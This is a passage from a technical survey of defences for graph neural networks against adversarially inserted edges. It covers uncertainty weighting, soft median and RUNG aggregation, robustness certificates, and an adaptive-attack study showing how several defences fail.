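Directed weights added 0.8 points on Cora but at most 0.3 on the other two, which is within the variation between runs. The learned thresholds account for almost all of the gain on Roman-empire.

Han and colleagues also varied $\beta$ on Cora and Citeseer. Reducing the weight of uncertain neighbours consistently worked better than deleting them ($\beta = 0$), so these neighbours still carry useful information. The tuned reduction was often mild, with $\beta$ above 0.5 in 21 of the 37 combinations. For IDGL, another GSL method, $\beta$ was 0.95 on Cora, so uncertain neighbours kept nearly all their weight and UnGSL worked mostly by amplifying confident ones.

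UnGSL adds little to the time of the second training run. On the arXiv citation network, IDGL converged in 105 seconds without UnGSL and 113 with it. These times evidently leave out the initial run that supplies the entropies. Including that run would roughly double the total.

### Random edges and chosen edges

UnGSL's only test with false edges used random ones. The next table shows IDGL's accuracy on Cora, in percent, as Han and colleagues added more random edges.

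| Random edges added | IDGL | IDGL with UnGSL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5 | 84.9 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 78.6 | 80.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 77.2 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 74.4 | 76.3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 73.1 | 75.3 | 2.2 |

UnGSL's gain grows with the noise but offsets only a small part of the damage. Adding 80% more edges lowered IDGL's score by 11.4 points, and UnGSL recovered 2.2 of them.

Random edges are also a poor substitute for an attack. In the original Nettack experiment, random links to other classes did far less damage than the ones Nettack chose. A model's advantage under random edges may disappear when an attacker chooses the edges. Jia and colleagues tested several models on Polblogs, including Pro-GNN, one of the GSL methods to which Han and colleagues added UnGSL.

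| Attack | GCN | RGCN | GAT | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Random edges | 81.3 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| DICE | 71.5 | 71.2 | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| Metattack | 63.1 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 65.2 |

On Polblogs, Pro-GNN was 5.2 points more accurate than the GCN under random edges but only 2.1 points more accurate under Metattack. The GAT's lead over the GCN shrank from 3.7 points to 0.5. RGCN had a small lead under random edges and fell slightly behind the GCN under Metattack, as it also did on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Polblogs has no node features, which handicaps methods that rely on them. On Cora, Pro-GNN was 10 points ahead of the GCN after Metattack, so learning the graph can also help against edges chosen by an attacker.

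UnGSL is particularly vulnerable to edges chosen by an attacker, because it increases the weight of confident neighbours whatever their class, and the most damaging neighbours are often easy to classify. The next table applies UnGSL's rule to t after the three insertions. It assumes all similarities are equal, t's own message keeps a weight of 1, and confident and uncertain neighbours get weights of 1.2 and 0.4, as in the earlier example. Without UnGSL, the sum at t is −1.

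| Uncertain neighbours | Weight of a1, a2 | Weight of b1, b2, b3 | Sum at t | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.6 | B |
| b1, b2, b3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 | A |
| a1, a2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −5.6 | B |

Like UAG, UnGSL restores the correct classification of t only when the inserted neighbours are the uncertain ones. If all the neighbours are confident, the rule slightly strengthens the wrong classification. If the genuine neighbours are the uncertain ones, the attacker needs two insertions instead of three.

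Dang and colleagues describe a realistic case in which a fraudster links to highly trusted accounts to make a detector confident that the fraudster is legitimate. UnGSL would give extra weight to messages from those trusted accounts.

The similarity $S_{ij}$ may not prevent this, because the auxiliary GNN computes its embeddings on the attacked graph. Suppose it averages each node's words with its neighbours' words once, and the nodes around t have no other links. The embedding of t then has a cosine similarity of 0.93 to b1's embedding and only 0.64 to a1's. GNNGuard's first layer avoids this because it compares the original features.

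### Calibrated and evidential uncertainty

Better uncertainty estimates might make these weights more reliable. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Evidential models estimate how much evidence supports each class, which distinguishes a node with conflicting evidence from one with hardly any. No published work seems to have weighted edges with either kind of estimate and then measured accuracy on graphs containing edges chosen by an attacker.

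The closest test is Dang and colleagues' evaluation of DCGC, a calibration method that increases the weight of informative edges. They attacked nine calibration methods with edges chosen to lower a GCN's confidence, then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On Cora, the gap was 0.028 for DCGC and between 0.066 and 0.125 for the other eight. On Pubmed, it was 0.065 for DCGC and between 0.120 and 0.162 for the others. But the attack is designed to leave predicted labels unchanged, so the test did not measure whether DCGC would prevent a misclassification.

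Chen and colleagues' model, EFGNN, is evidential but weights whole neighbourhoods instead of edges. It collects evidence separately from a node's own features, from its one-step average, from its two-step average and so on. If the evidence for class $k$ is $e_k$ and there are $K$ classes, the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

EFGNN then combines the depths with a rule that amounts to adding up their evidence. Suppose t's own words supply 3 units for class A, with an uncertainty of 0.4, and its attacked neighbourhood supplies 8 units for class B, with an uncertainty of 0.2. The model then predicts B with an uncertainty of only 0.15. Chen and colleagues prove that combining depths never increases uncertainty, even when the depths contradict each other, although their training loss penalises conflicting evidence. They describe EFGNN as robust to potential attacks, but their stress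 test adds random noise to the features and does not change the edges.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, attach a small network to a trained GNN to estimate how much evidence supports each prediction. They use the estimate to detect misclassified nodes and nodes unlike the training data, not to change edge weights. They found that training with the standard evidential loss tends to produce high evidence estimates even for unfamiliar nodes, and added two loss terms to correct this.

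Results from image classification give another reason for caution. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two evidential methods were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong.

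## Soft median and RUNG: aggregation that resists outlying neighbours

The defences described so far measure a property of an edge or node, such as shared words or entropy, and use it to adjust an ordinary average. Robust aggregation replaces the average itself. Statisticians prefer medians to means when some data may be corrupt, and a GNN can combine the messages from a node's neighbours in the same way, with messages from the attacker's nodes as the outliers.

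### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. For an estimator $\mu$ and a set $X$ of $n$ points,

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{1 \le m \le n}\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde X}\|\mu(X) - \mu(\tilde X)\| = \infty\Big\}$$

where $\tilde X$ is any dataset that differs from $X$ in $m$ points. A single extreme value can move a mean any distance, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches 0 as the data grow. For a median it is about 0.5, the highest value possible for estimators of this kind.

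After two insertions in the toy graph, the five values at t are 2, 3, 2, −3 and −2. Their mean has fallen to 0.4, but their median is still 2. After the third insertion, three of the six values come from inserted edges, and the median drops to 0, midway between −2 and 2.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, argue that the mean's sensitivity to outliers contributes to the vulnerability of GNNs. In one Nettack attack they plotted, inserted neighbours pulled the GCN's output outside the region spanned by the genuine inputs when they made up only about a quarter of a node's inputs. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of inputs that must be corrupted to move the output arbitrarily far, is only a rough guide to robustness. It allows infinitely extreme values, whereas an attacker has to choose among existing nodes, and it does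 not account for small shifts, which can be enough to change a label.

### From the medoid to the soft median

An exact median is awkward inside a neural network because it selects one value, and only that value receives a gradient during training. Geisler and colleagues began with the medoid, which is the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and replaced the selection with a weighted average. In this soft medoid, a point's weight falls exponentially with its total distance to the other points. The soft medoid is slow because it needs the distance between every pair of neighbours. On Cora-ML, one round of training took 211 milliseconds, compared with 7 for a GCN on the same enlarged neighbourhoods.

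In 2021, Geisler and colleagues introduced a cheaper version, the soft median:

1. Take the median of the neighbours' messages in each dimension separately, including the node's own message. This gives a central point $\bar x$.
2. Measure the distance $c_v = \|\bar x - x_v\|$ from this point to every message $x_v$.
3. Turn the distances into weights that add up to 1, and average the messages with these weights:

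$$\mu(X) = \sum_v s_v\, x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\big(-c_v / (T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big(-c_u / (T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the weights fall with distance. As $T$ approaches 0, the formula selects the message closest to the median, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the plain mean. The full model also multiplies each $s_v$ by the usual edge weight, so at very high temperatures it reduces to the GCN.

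The scores in the toy graph have one dimension, so $d = 1$. The next table uses $T = 1$, and its last row adds a fourth neighbour with a score of −3.

| Inserted neighbours | Mean | Median | Soft median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.57 | −2 | −2.43 |

The soft median hardly moves with two insertions. With four, it does worse than the mean, because the attacker's nodes are the majority and the formula discards t, a1 and a2 as outliers. GNNGuard's cosine weights compare each neighbour with t, whereas the soft median compares it with the whole neighbourhood, in which t's message is only one of the values.

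A low temperature filters neighbours more strictly, but it also discards useful variation among genuine ones. With two insertions, the soft median is 2.00 at $T = 0.2$ but only 1.22 at $T = 5$. When Geisler and colleagues lowered the soft medoid's temperature from 1 to 0.2 on Cora-ML, provable robustness increased, but accuracy on the clean graph fell from 82.3% to 77.0%. Below about 0.2, robustness fell again, probably because the average then depended on a single neighbour.

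### Enlarging small neighbourhoods

Most nodes in real graphs have few links, and a median of only three values offers little protection. Both versions therefore use graph diffusion, which replaces the original edges with weighted links to nodes that a random walk from the target often reaches. At each step, the walk returns to the target with a fixed probability, 0.15 in most of the experiments. The model keeps the 64 nodes that the walk reaches most often, so even a node with two links gets a large neighbourhood.

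Diffusion and robust aggregation work much better together than separately. Diffusion alone barely increased the provable robustness of a GCN, and Geisler and colleagues write that the soft median would lose much of its robustness without diffusion. But the random walks used in diffusion also follow the attacker's edges. The proof for weighted neighbours requires the attacker's nodes to have less than half of the total weight, and diffusion doesn't guarantee this when most of a node's edges are false.

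### Results on small and large graphs

The next table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML after PR-BCD attacks on the whole graph. The transfer attack used edges chosen against a GCN.

| Model | Clean | Transfer, 10% of edges | Adaptive, 10% | Adaptive, 25% | Adaptive, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 14.1 |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
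| Soft median with diffusion | 82.4 | 75.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |

At a 10% budget, the adaptive attack reduced the soft median's lead over diffusion alone from 7.8 points to 4.5. The defence still helped at every budget in the table. But a network that ignores edges reaches about 60% accuracy on Cora-ML, and the soft median fell below that at some budget between 25% and 50% of edges. An adaptive greedy attack was weaker than PR-BCD. With a 10% budget, it left the soft median at 74.9%, almost six points higher than PR-BCD did.

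For large graphs, Geisler and colleagues built the soft median into PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated message passing with a single average over the nodes that diffusion selects. After a transfer attack on 10% of the edges in the arXiv citation network, PPRGo scored 56.7% with the soft median and 50.7% without it, while a GCN scored 23.5%. Most of the improvement over the GCN comes from PPRGo itself. The corresponding scores on the graph of 2.4 million products were 69.5%, 67.2% and 46.5%.

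The soft median made a much larger difference in attacks on single nodes, which were adaptive. On the product graph, with a budget of half the target's links, it cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to 1%. Products have about 50 links on average, so a budget of half leaves a clear majority of genuine neighbours. On a citation network of 111 million papers, with a budget of a quarter of the links, the soft median cut the rate from about 90% to 30%. Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked seven defences adaptively, including the soft median.

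### Aggregation as a smoothing problem

*Robust Unbiased Aggregation*, or RUNG, comes from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, by Hou, Feng and colleagues. They begin by describing aggregation as a compromise between two aims: linked nodes should have similar representations, and each node should stay close to what its own features suggest. The model looks for the representations $f_i$ that minimise

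$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \rho\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\big\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is node $i$'s degree, $f_i^{(0)}$ is the output of a network that sees only the node's own features, and $\rho$ is a penalty on the difference across an edge. Many GNNs correspond to a particular choice of $\rho$.

With the squared penalty $\rho(y) = y^2$, the solution is an ordinary average. A neighbour's pull grows with its distance, so outliers have the most influence. With the absolute penalty $\rho(y) = y$, every neighbour pulls equally hard at any distance, as in a median. Hou and colleagues show that the soft median and two other defences, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, approximately solve versions of this problem. This would explain why the three performed so similarly in their tests.

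The absolute penalty limits the influence of one false edge but never removes it. Each insertion adds the same small pull in the attacker's direction, and this bias accumulates. RUNG instead uses the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed to reduce the same kind of bias in regression:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & y < \gamma \\[1.5ex] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

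For small differences, this is close to the absolute penalty. Beyond the threshold $\gamma$ it is flat, so moving the two nodes closer does not reduce the penalty, and the edge does not pull them together.

The table compares the three penalties in the toy graph. For each penalty, it gives the value at t that minimises the objective when the neighbours' scores are fixed and the degrees are ignored. It uses $\lambda = 1/9$ and $\gamma = 3$, which are close to the paper's settings.

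| Penalty | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.05 | −0.54 |
| Absolute | 2 | −2 |
| Levels off at 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under the absolute penalty, two inserted neighbours exactly balance a1 and a2, so t's own features determine the result. Adding the third shifts the result towards the inserted neighbours. Under RUNG's penalty, none of the three has any effect, because each lies more than 3 away from t's score of +2.

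### RUNG's edge weights

RUNG solves the problem by repeated averaging:

1. Compute $f_i^{(0)}$ for every node from its features.
2. Measure the difference $y_{ij}$ across every edge, after dividing each representation by the square root of its node's degree.
3. Give the edge the weight $W_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\big)$.
4. Update every node with

$$f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j W_{ij}\, f_j/\sqrt{d_i d_j} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j W_{ij}/d_i + \lambda}$$

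5. Return to step 2. The experiments used ten rounds.

The weight is the rate at which the penalty rises with the squared difference. With $\gamma = 3$, it is 0.33 for a difference of 1, 0.08 for a difference of 2, and zero from 3 upwards. The absolute penalty gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.17 for differences of 1, 2 and 3, and its weights never reach zero. Hou and colleagues prove that the objective never increases from one round to the next, without any step-size tuning.

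The objective can have several local minima, so the result depends on the starting point. In a simulation with the same penalty but no own-features term, the estimate converged to the centre of the genuine points while they were the majority, but to the outliers once these exceeded half. RUNG starts from each node's own features and includes them in every update, which can keep the node's representation close to them even when most of its neighbours are false.

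RUNG also keeps the learned transformation separate from the averaging. A GCN applies a new weight matrix in every layer, so two nodes that are far apart in one layer may be close together in the next, where an edge that the defence had removed can return. In an adaptive attack on 20% of Cora-ML's edges, a version of RUNG built on a GCN scored 64.3%, compared with 71.8% for the standard version.

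### RUNG under adaptive attack

Hou and colleagues trained every model, then attacked it directly with the projected gradient attack. The table shows percentage accuracy on individually targeted nodes in Cora-ML. The attack budget is given as a share of the target node's links.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
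| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| RUNG with absolute penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The soft median's accuracy collapses between 100% and 150%, about as expected from its breakdown point. At 100%, a node with $d$ genuine links has at most $d$ false neighbours and $d + 1$ genuine values, counting its own. At 150%, false neighbours are usually the majority. On Citeseer, the soft median's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 8.7% over the same interval. The two versions of RUNG differ only in the penalty, so the gap between them is good evidence that the improvement comes from the penalty levelling off.

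At the largest budgets, RUNG does no better than a features-only network, which ignores the edges. RUNG scores 69.3% on Cora-ML and the features-only network 72.6%, a difference well within the reported variation. On Citeseer, the scores are 61.3% and 69.3%. Results are similar under global attacks. With 40% of Cora-ML's edges changed, RUNG scored 65.1% and the features-only network 65.0%. RUNG's practical advantage is for a defender who does not know whether the graph is under attack. It keeps 84.6% accuracy if the graph is clean, and loses little more than the benefit of the edges if the graph is attacked. RUNG improves less on earlier methods when attacks are smaller. With 10% of edges changed, it scored 75.7% and the soft median 75.5%.

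A smaller $\gamma$ removes more edges, which helps under heavy attack but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Hou and colleagues chose RUNG's settings for robustness, while keeping the loss of accuracy on the clean graph below one point, but took the rival methods' defence-specific settings from the original papers. This may have favoured RUNG. Training on attacked graphs raised RUNG's accuracy at the 40% budget from 65.1% to 69.1%.

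A weight of exactly zero might also weaken a gradient attack, because the gradient then doesn't show that an edge could become useful after other changes. If that were a serious problem, edges chosen against another model should sometimes do more damage than edges chosen against RUNG. Hou and colleagues tried transfer attacks from every baseline, and all were weaker than the adaptive attack. For instance, edges chosen against a GCN left RUNG at 77.9% accuracy with the 40% budget. They also found that the adaptive attack mostly chose edges between nodes with similar representations, as expected from RUNG's weights.

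On the arXiv network, RUNG scored 61.2% after a 10% attack, compared with 50.1% for the soft median and 41.8% for a GCN. The attack may not have been very strong. Geisler and colleagues reduced a GCN to 23.5% on the same network with the same budget, although the two GCNs may have differed. All the main tests used homophilous citation networks, where a large difference between linked nodes is a reasonable warning sign. A 2026 benchmark has since tested RUNG on heterophilous graphs.

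### Certificates against edge insertion

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no set of changes up to a given size can alter the prediction.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, obtain certificates for any GNN by randomised smoothing:

1. Make many random copies of the graph, a million in their graph experiments, by deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing one with probability $p_+$.
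2. Classify the node in every copy and output the class with the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound on that class's true share, which holds with 99% confidence.
4. Work out the smallest share the class could have after a given number of insertions and deletions, for any classifier that produced this vote. If it is above one half, the prediction is certified.

Edges and missing edges need separate flip probabilities because graphs are sparse. Flipping each entry of Cora-ML's adjacency matrix with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per paper. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues set the probability of deleting an edge, $p_-$, to 0.4 and the probability of adding one, $p_+$, to 0.00002.

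For example, suppose each copy is made only by deleting edges, each with probability $p_- = 0.6$, and 90% of the clean graph's copies vote for class A. If an attacker inserts one edge, 60% of the new copies will lack it. These are distributed exactly like copies of the clean graph, so 90% of them vote for A. Even if every other copy votes for B, A keeps at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the vote. With two inserted edges, only 36% of copies lack both, and the guarantee fails. The same 90% vote would be enough to certify the prediction against three deletions. Bojchevski and colleagues also found that insertions were the hardest changes to certify.

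Both studies of robust aggregation used this method. The next table gives the average number of insertions it could certify per node, counting misclassified nodes as zero. The accuracies are for Cora-ML, without the random copies.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Insertions, Cora-ML | Insertions, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.3 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard filter | 77.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| RGCN | 79.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
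| Soft medoid, T = 1 | 82.3 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Soft medoid, T = 0.2 | 77.0 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Soft median | 83.3 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The soft median tripled the GCN's figure on Cora-ML and raised it fivefold on Citeseer, with no loss of accuracy. For nodes with few links, Geisler and colleagues report up to eightfold improvements on a broader measure that also covers deletions. The Jaccard filter and RGCN did worse than the undefended GCN. Even for the best models, the guarantee covered less than one inserted edge per node on average, far below the budgets in the attack experiments. It applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the GNN, and only to changes made after training.

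Certificates against deletion can also help a defender whose graph may already contain false edges. Deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, so if a prediction is certified against that many deletions, the false edges cannot have changed it. On Cora-ML, smoothing certified an average of 5.4 deletions per correctly classified node with the GCN, and 6.3 with the soft medoid at $T = 0.2$.

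## The 2022 adaptive-attack study: defences tested by attackers who know them

The papers that introduced the Jaccard filter, GNNGuard, RGCN and UAG report tests only against attackers who ignored the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked three of these four defences, and four others, with edges chosen to get past each one. Under these attacks, most of the seven were about as fragile as an undefended GCN, and some were more fragile.

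Research on image classifiers went through the same correction a few years earlier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting manipulated images. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences that had worked mainly by denying the attacker useful gradients. Adaptive attacks then became the accepted test for image models, but almost nobody had applied them to GNN defences. One exception was the soft median, which Geisler and colleagues had attacked directly.

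### Seven defences out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work and generally took one from each category, preferring highly cited methods with public code. Before running any experiments, they settled on the Jaccard filter, GNN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, the soft median with diffusion, and GRAND. GRAND blanks out the features of random nodes, averages the rest over several steps of the graph, and trains a classifier to give consistent predictions.

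UAG and UM-GNN are among the 49 defences listed but not the seven tested. RGCN represents UAG's category. The study excludes UM-GNN's category, a miscellaneous group of three, because two of the three were not designed as defences, though this reason does not apply to UM-GNN. The study also leaves out adversarial training, partly because a defender with a poisoned graph would train the model to be robust around the wrong graph.

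The experiments used five random splits each of Citeseer and a dataset labelled Cora ML, which has 2,485 papers and a vocabulary of 1,433 words. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* gives the same figures for the largest connected part of Cora, so the dataset used here is probably not the 2,810-paper Cora-ML on which Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack.

Many of the defences did badly in the first trials with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to withstand adaptive attacks better without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Tuning helped most of the models, though not GNNGuard. Tuning both the defences and the GCN makes the comparison fairer, since a defence can look good only because its designers compared it with a poorly tuned GCN.

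### Meta-PGD and the other attacks

The attacker in this study knows the graph, the labels, the trained parameters and every step of the defence. Only the budget limits the attack, at up to 15% of all edges in global attacks and up to twice the target's number of links in targeted ones. Each split has 120 targets, divided evenly into six groups by number of links, from nodes with one link to nodes with 15 to 25.

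For global evasion, the main attack is the projected gradient attack, applied to the defended model instead of a surrogate. For global poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues reused the evasion edges, ran Metattack, and introduced Meta-PGD, which combines the fractional edges of the projected gradient attack with Metattack's gradient through the training run. In each round of Meta-PGD, the attacker trains the model from scratch on the graph with its fractional changes, differentiates the attack loss through the whole training run, and updates all the fractional values at once along this meta-gradient. The projection onto the budget and the final sampling work as in the projected gradient attack, except that the attacker draws 100 graphs instead of 20.

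Unlike Metattack, which makes one permanent flip at a time, Meta-PGD can reverse an early choice. It was slightly more successful overall, though not in every case. It can stall if all the values start at zero, so against difficult defences it starts from edges that worked on another model. Xu and colleagues had earlier tried to poison a GCN by alternately updating the edges and the weights, but this is weaker than reusing edges from an evasion attack.

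The simplest targeted attack, greedy brute force, was often the most effective. It tries every change to an edge at the target or at one of its neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the most harmful change. It needs no gradient, so it adapts to any defence automatically. The targeted poisoning attacks reuse the edges found by the evasion attacks.

For each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues recorded the result of the strongest attack. They also tried the edges that had worked best against each of the other models, but these rarely lowered a defence's result much further.

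### Measuring robustness over all budgets

A single budget can flatter a defence that happens to do well at that point. The study therefore uses the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a features-only network. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the two accuracies are equal, because beyond it the defender would get better accuracy by discarding the edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the result so that the features-only network scores 0 and a model with perfect accuracy scores 1.

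Suppose a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% to the features-only level of 64% as the attacker changes up to 10% of the edges. The area between the accuracy line and that level is a triangle. If a better attack reaches that level with 6% of the edges, the area shrinks by 40%, although accuracy on the clean graph is the same. In this example, a 40% lower RAUC means that the attacker needs 40% fewer edges to make the graph useless, not that accuracy is 40% lower.

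The study uses the ordinary area under the curve for targeted attacks, without a stopping point, because these attacks break nearly every target within the maximum budget.

### What adaptive attacks did to the scores

The next table gives RAUC under global attacks on Cora ML. In the "GCN edges" columns, the attacker chose edges to attack a GCN and then tried them on each defence. This attack is already adaptive for the GCN, so the GCN has the same score in both columns.

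| Model | Poisoning, GCN edges | Poisoning, adaptive | Evasion, GCN edges | Evasion, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard filter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Soft median | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
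| GNN-SVD | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

When the edges are chosen against the GCN, every defence looks better than no defence, and GNNGuard's score under poisoning is more than twice the GCN's. Under adaptive poisoning, GNNGuard and the Jaccard filter both fall to 0.10, slightly below the GCN. Edges chosen against Pro-GNN reduce the GCN to 0.10 as well. When each model faces the edges that lower its score most, including those chosen against other models, every model except GNN-SVD scores between 0.10 and 0.13.

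The differences are clearer under evasion. The soft median still leads the GCN by 0.08, down from 0.19 with edges chosen to attack the GCN. GNNGuard drops from 0.39 to 0.15, well below the model it was supposed to protect.

Across all the settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues report that adaptive attacks lowered the area by 40% on average, with a statistically significant drop in 85% of cases. GNN-SVD's large drop raises this average. In the table, the mean relative drop over the seven defences is about 44% for poisoning and 43% for evasion, but without GNN-SVD it is 36% and 35%. The drops also vary widely between defences. Adaptive poisoning lowered GNNGuard's score by 62% and GRAND's by 19%.

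Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN against global attacks, and most of the others made little difference. Results also depended on the dataset. GRAND, for example, was more robust on Citeseer than on Cora ML. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to have a higher RAUC, which Mujkanovic and colleagues take as evidence that robustness to edge changes need not reduce accuracy. Some of this correlation comes from how RAUC is measured, since a curve that starts higher has more area under it.

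The scores probably overstate the defences' robustness more than the GCN's. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, but these defences had faced little or no adaptive attack before this study. Better attacks could lower their scores further.

### How each rule gave way

A rule that deletes every edge scoring below a threshold gives those edges a gradient of zero, which can stop a gradient attack without making the model robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced hard thresholds with smoother substitutes while searching for which edges to attack. They then tested the chosen edges against the unmodified defence.

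The Jaccard filter did not require that, and a first working attack took about half an hour. The filter deletes edges between papers with no words in common, so Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded such edges from Nettack and the brute-force attack. A gradient attack avoids them automatically, because a deleted edge has no gradient. Enough harmful edges remained, and these connected papers of different classes as often as the edges chosen against an undefended GCN. Attacks on an undefended model therefore typically choose edges between papers with no words in common, but other edges can also be harmful.

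The same weakness appeared on a much larger graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of the filter for numerical features, using cosine similarity, and tested it on the arXiv citation network with PR-BCD. It gave some protection against edges chosen to attack a GCN, but under adaptive attack it did slightly worse than the GCN. They ran this test with only one random seed. The result is still relevant to the filter that Ma and colleagues built from language-model embeddings, which also uses cosine similarity and was tested only against attacks that did not take it into account.

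GNNGuard weights edges by cosine similarity and, in its released code, discards those below 0.1. Mujkanovic and colleagues changed the cut-off to let gradients through and increased a small constant that prevents division by near-zero numbers. The resulting attacks linked nodes with very similar features, and more of the linked pairs shared a class than in attacks on the GCN. GNNGuard evidently blocks some cross-class edges, which forces the attacker to look for others.

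The attacker also relied more on deleting edges against the defences. In targeted attacks, deletions made up 13.9% of the changes against GNNGuard and 17.3% against the soft median, compared with 2.3% against the GCN. The study tested GNNGuard's released code, which weights edges less unequally than Zhang and Zitnik's paper describes.

The soft median measures each neighbour's distance from the median of the neighbourhood. A node that is not yet a neighbour has no such distance, and so no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore computed the distance to every node in the graph during the search, and switched off the step that keeps only the 64 most strongly connected nodes. They also started the search from edges that had worked on other models. The targeted attacks then added neighbours that were more similar to the target than those added in attacks on a GCN, presumably so that the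 soft median would not treat them as outliers.

Poisoning RGCN required only one adjustment, to keep its noise term numerically stable. RGCN's weights depend on each node's variance and are differentiable throughout, so an ordinary gradient attack accounts for them. Adaptive attacks reduced RGCN's score less than the Jaccard filter's or GNNGuard's, mainly because it had gained less to begin with.

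GNN-SVD shows how badly a defence can fail when an attacker finds the right substitute. Its low-rank approximation keeps the broad pattern of links and smooths away details. Nettack's edges usually count as details. The exact gradient through this step is too unstable to use, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it with

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ is the attacker's change, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of an edge between $i$ and $j$ survives. The weights are highest at nodes with many links. The nodes whose edges the attack changed had an average degree of about 20, compared with 2 in global attacks on the GCN. Changing 2.5% of Cora ML's edges before training left GNN-SVD with 24% accuracy, and changing 5% after training left it with 9%.

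### The toy graph with an informed attacker

In the toy graph, an attacker who knows about the Jaccard filter can use class B nodes with the word vector 100111. Each scores −2 and shares one word with t (Jaccard similarity 0.2, cosine similarity 0.354), so a filter that deletes only edges with zero similarity keeps its edge to t.

The next table shows the average at t as the attacker adds these nodes. The GNNGuard columns use the weights from Zhang and Zitnik's paper, without the pruning step.

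| Nodes added | Jaccard filter | GNNGuard's weights | GNNGuard's weights, link to a1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.80 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.48 | −0.46 |
| 6 | −0.56 | 0.02 | −0.83 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −0.16 | −0.96 |

The filter raises the number of insertions needed from three to four, and GNNGuard's weights raise it to seven. Down-weighting therefore makes the attacker insert more edges but does not prevent the attack. The extra insertions can matter if each false link could be detected.

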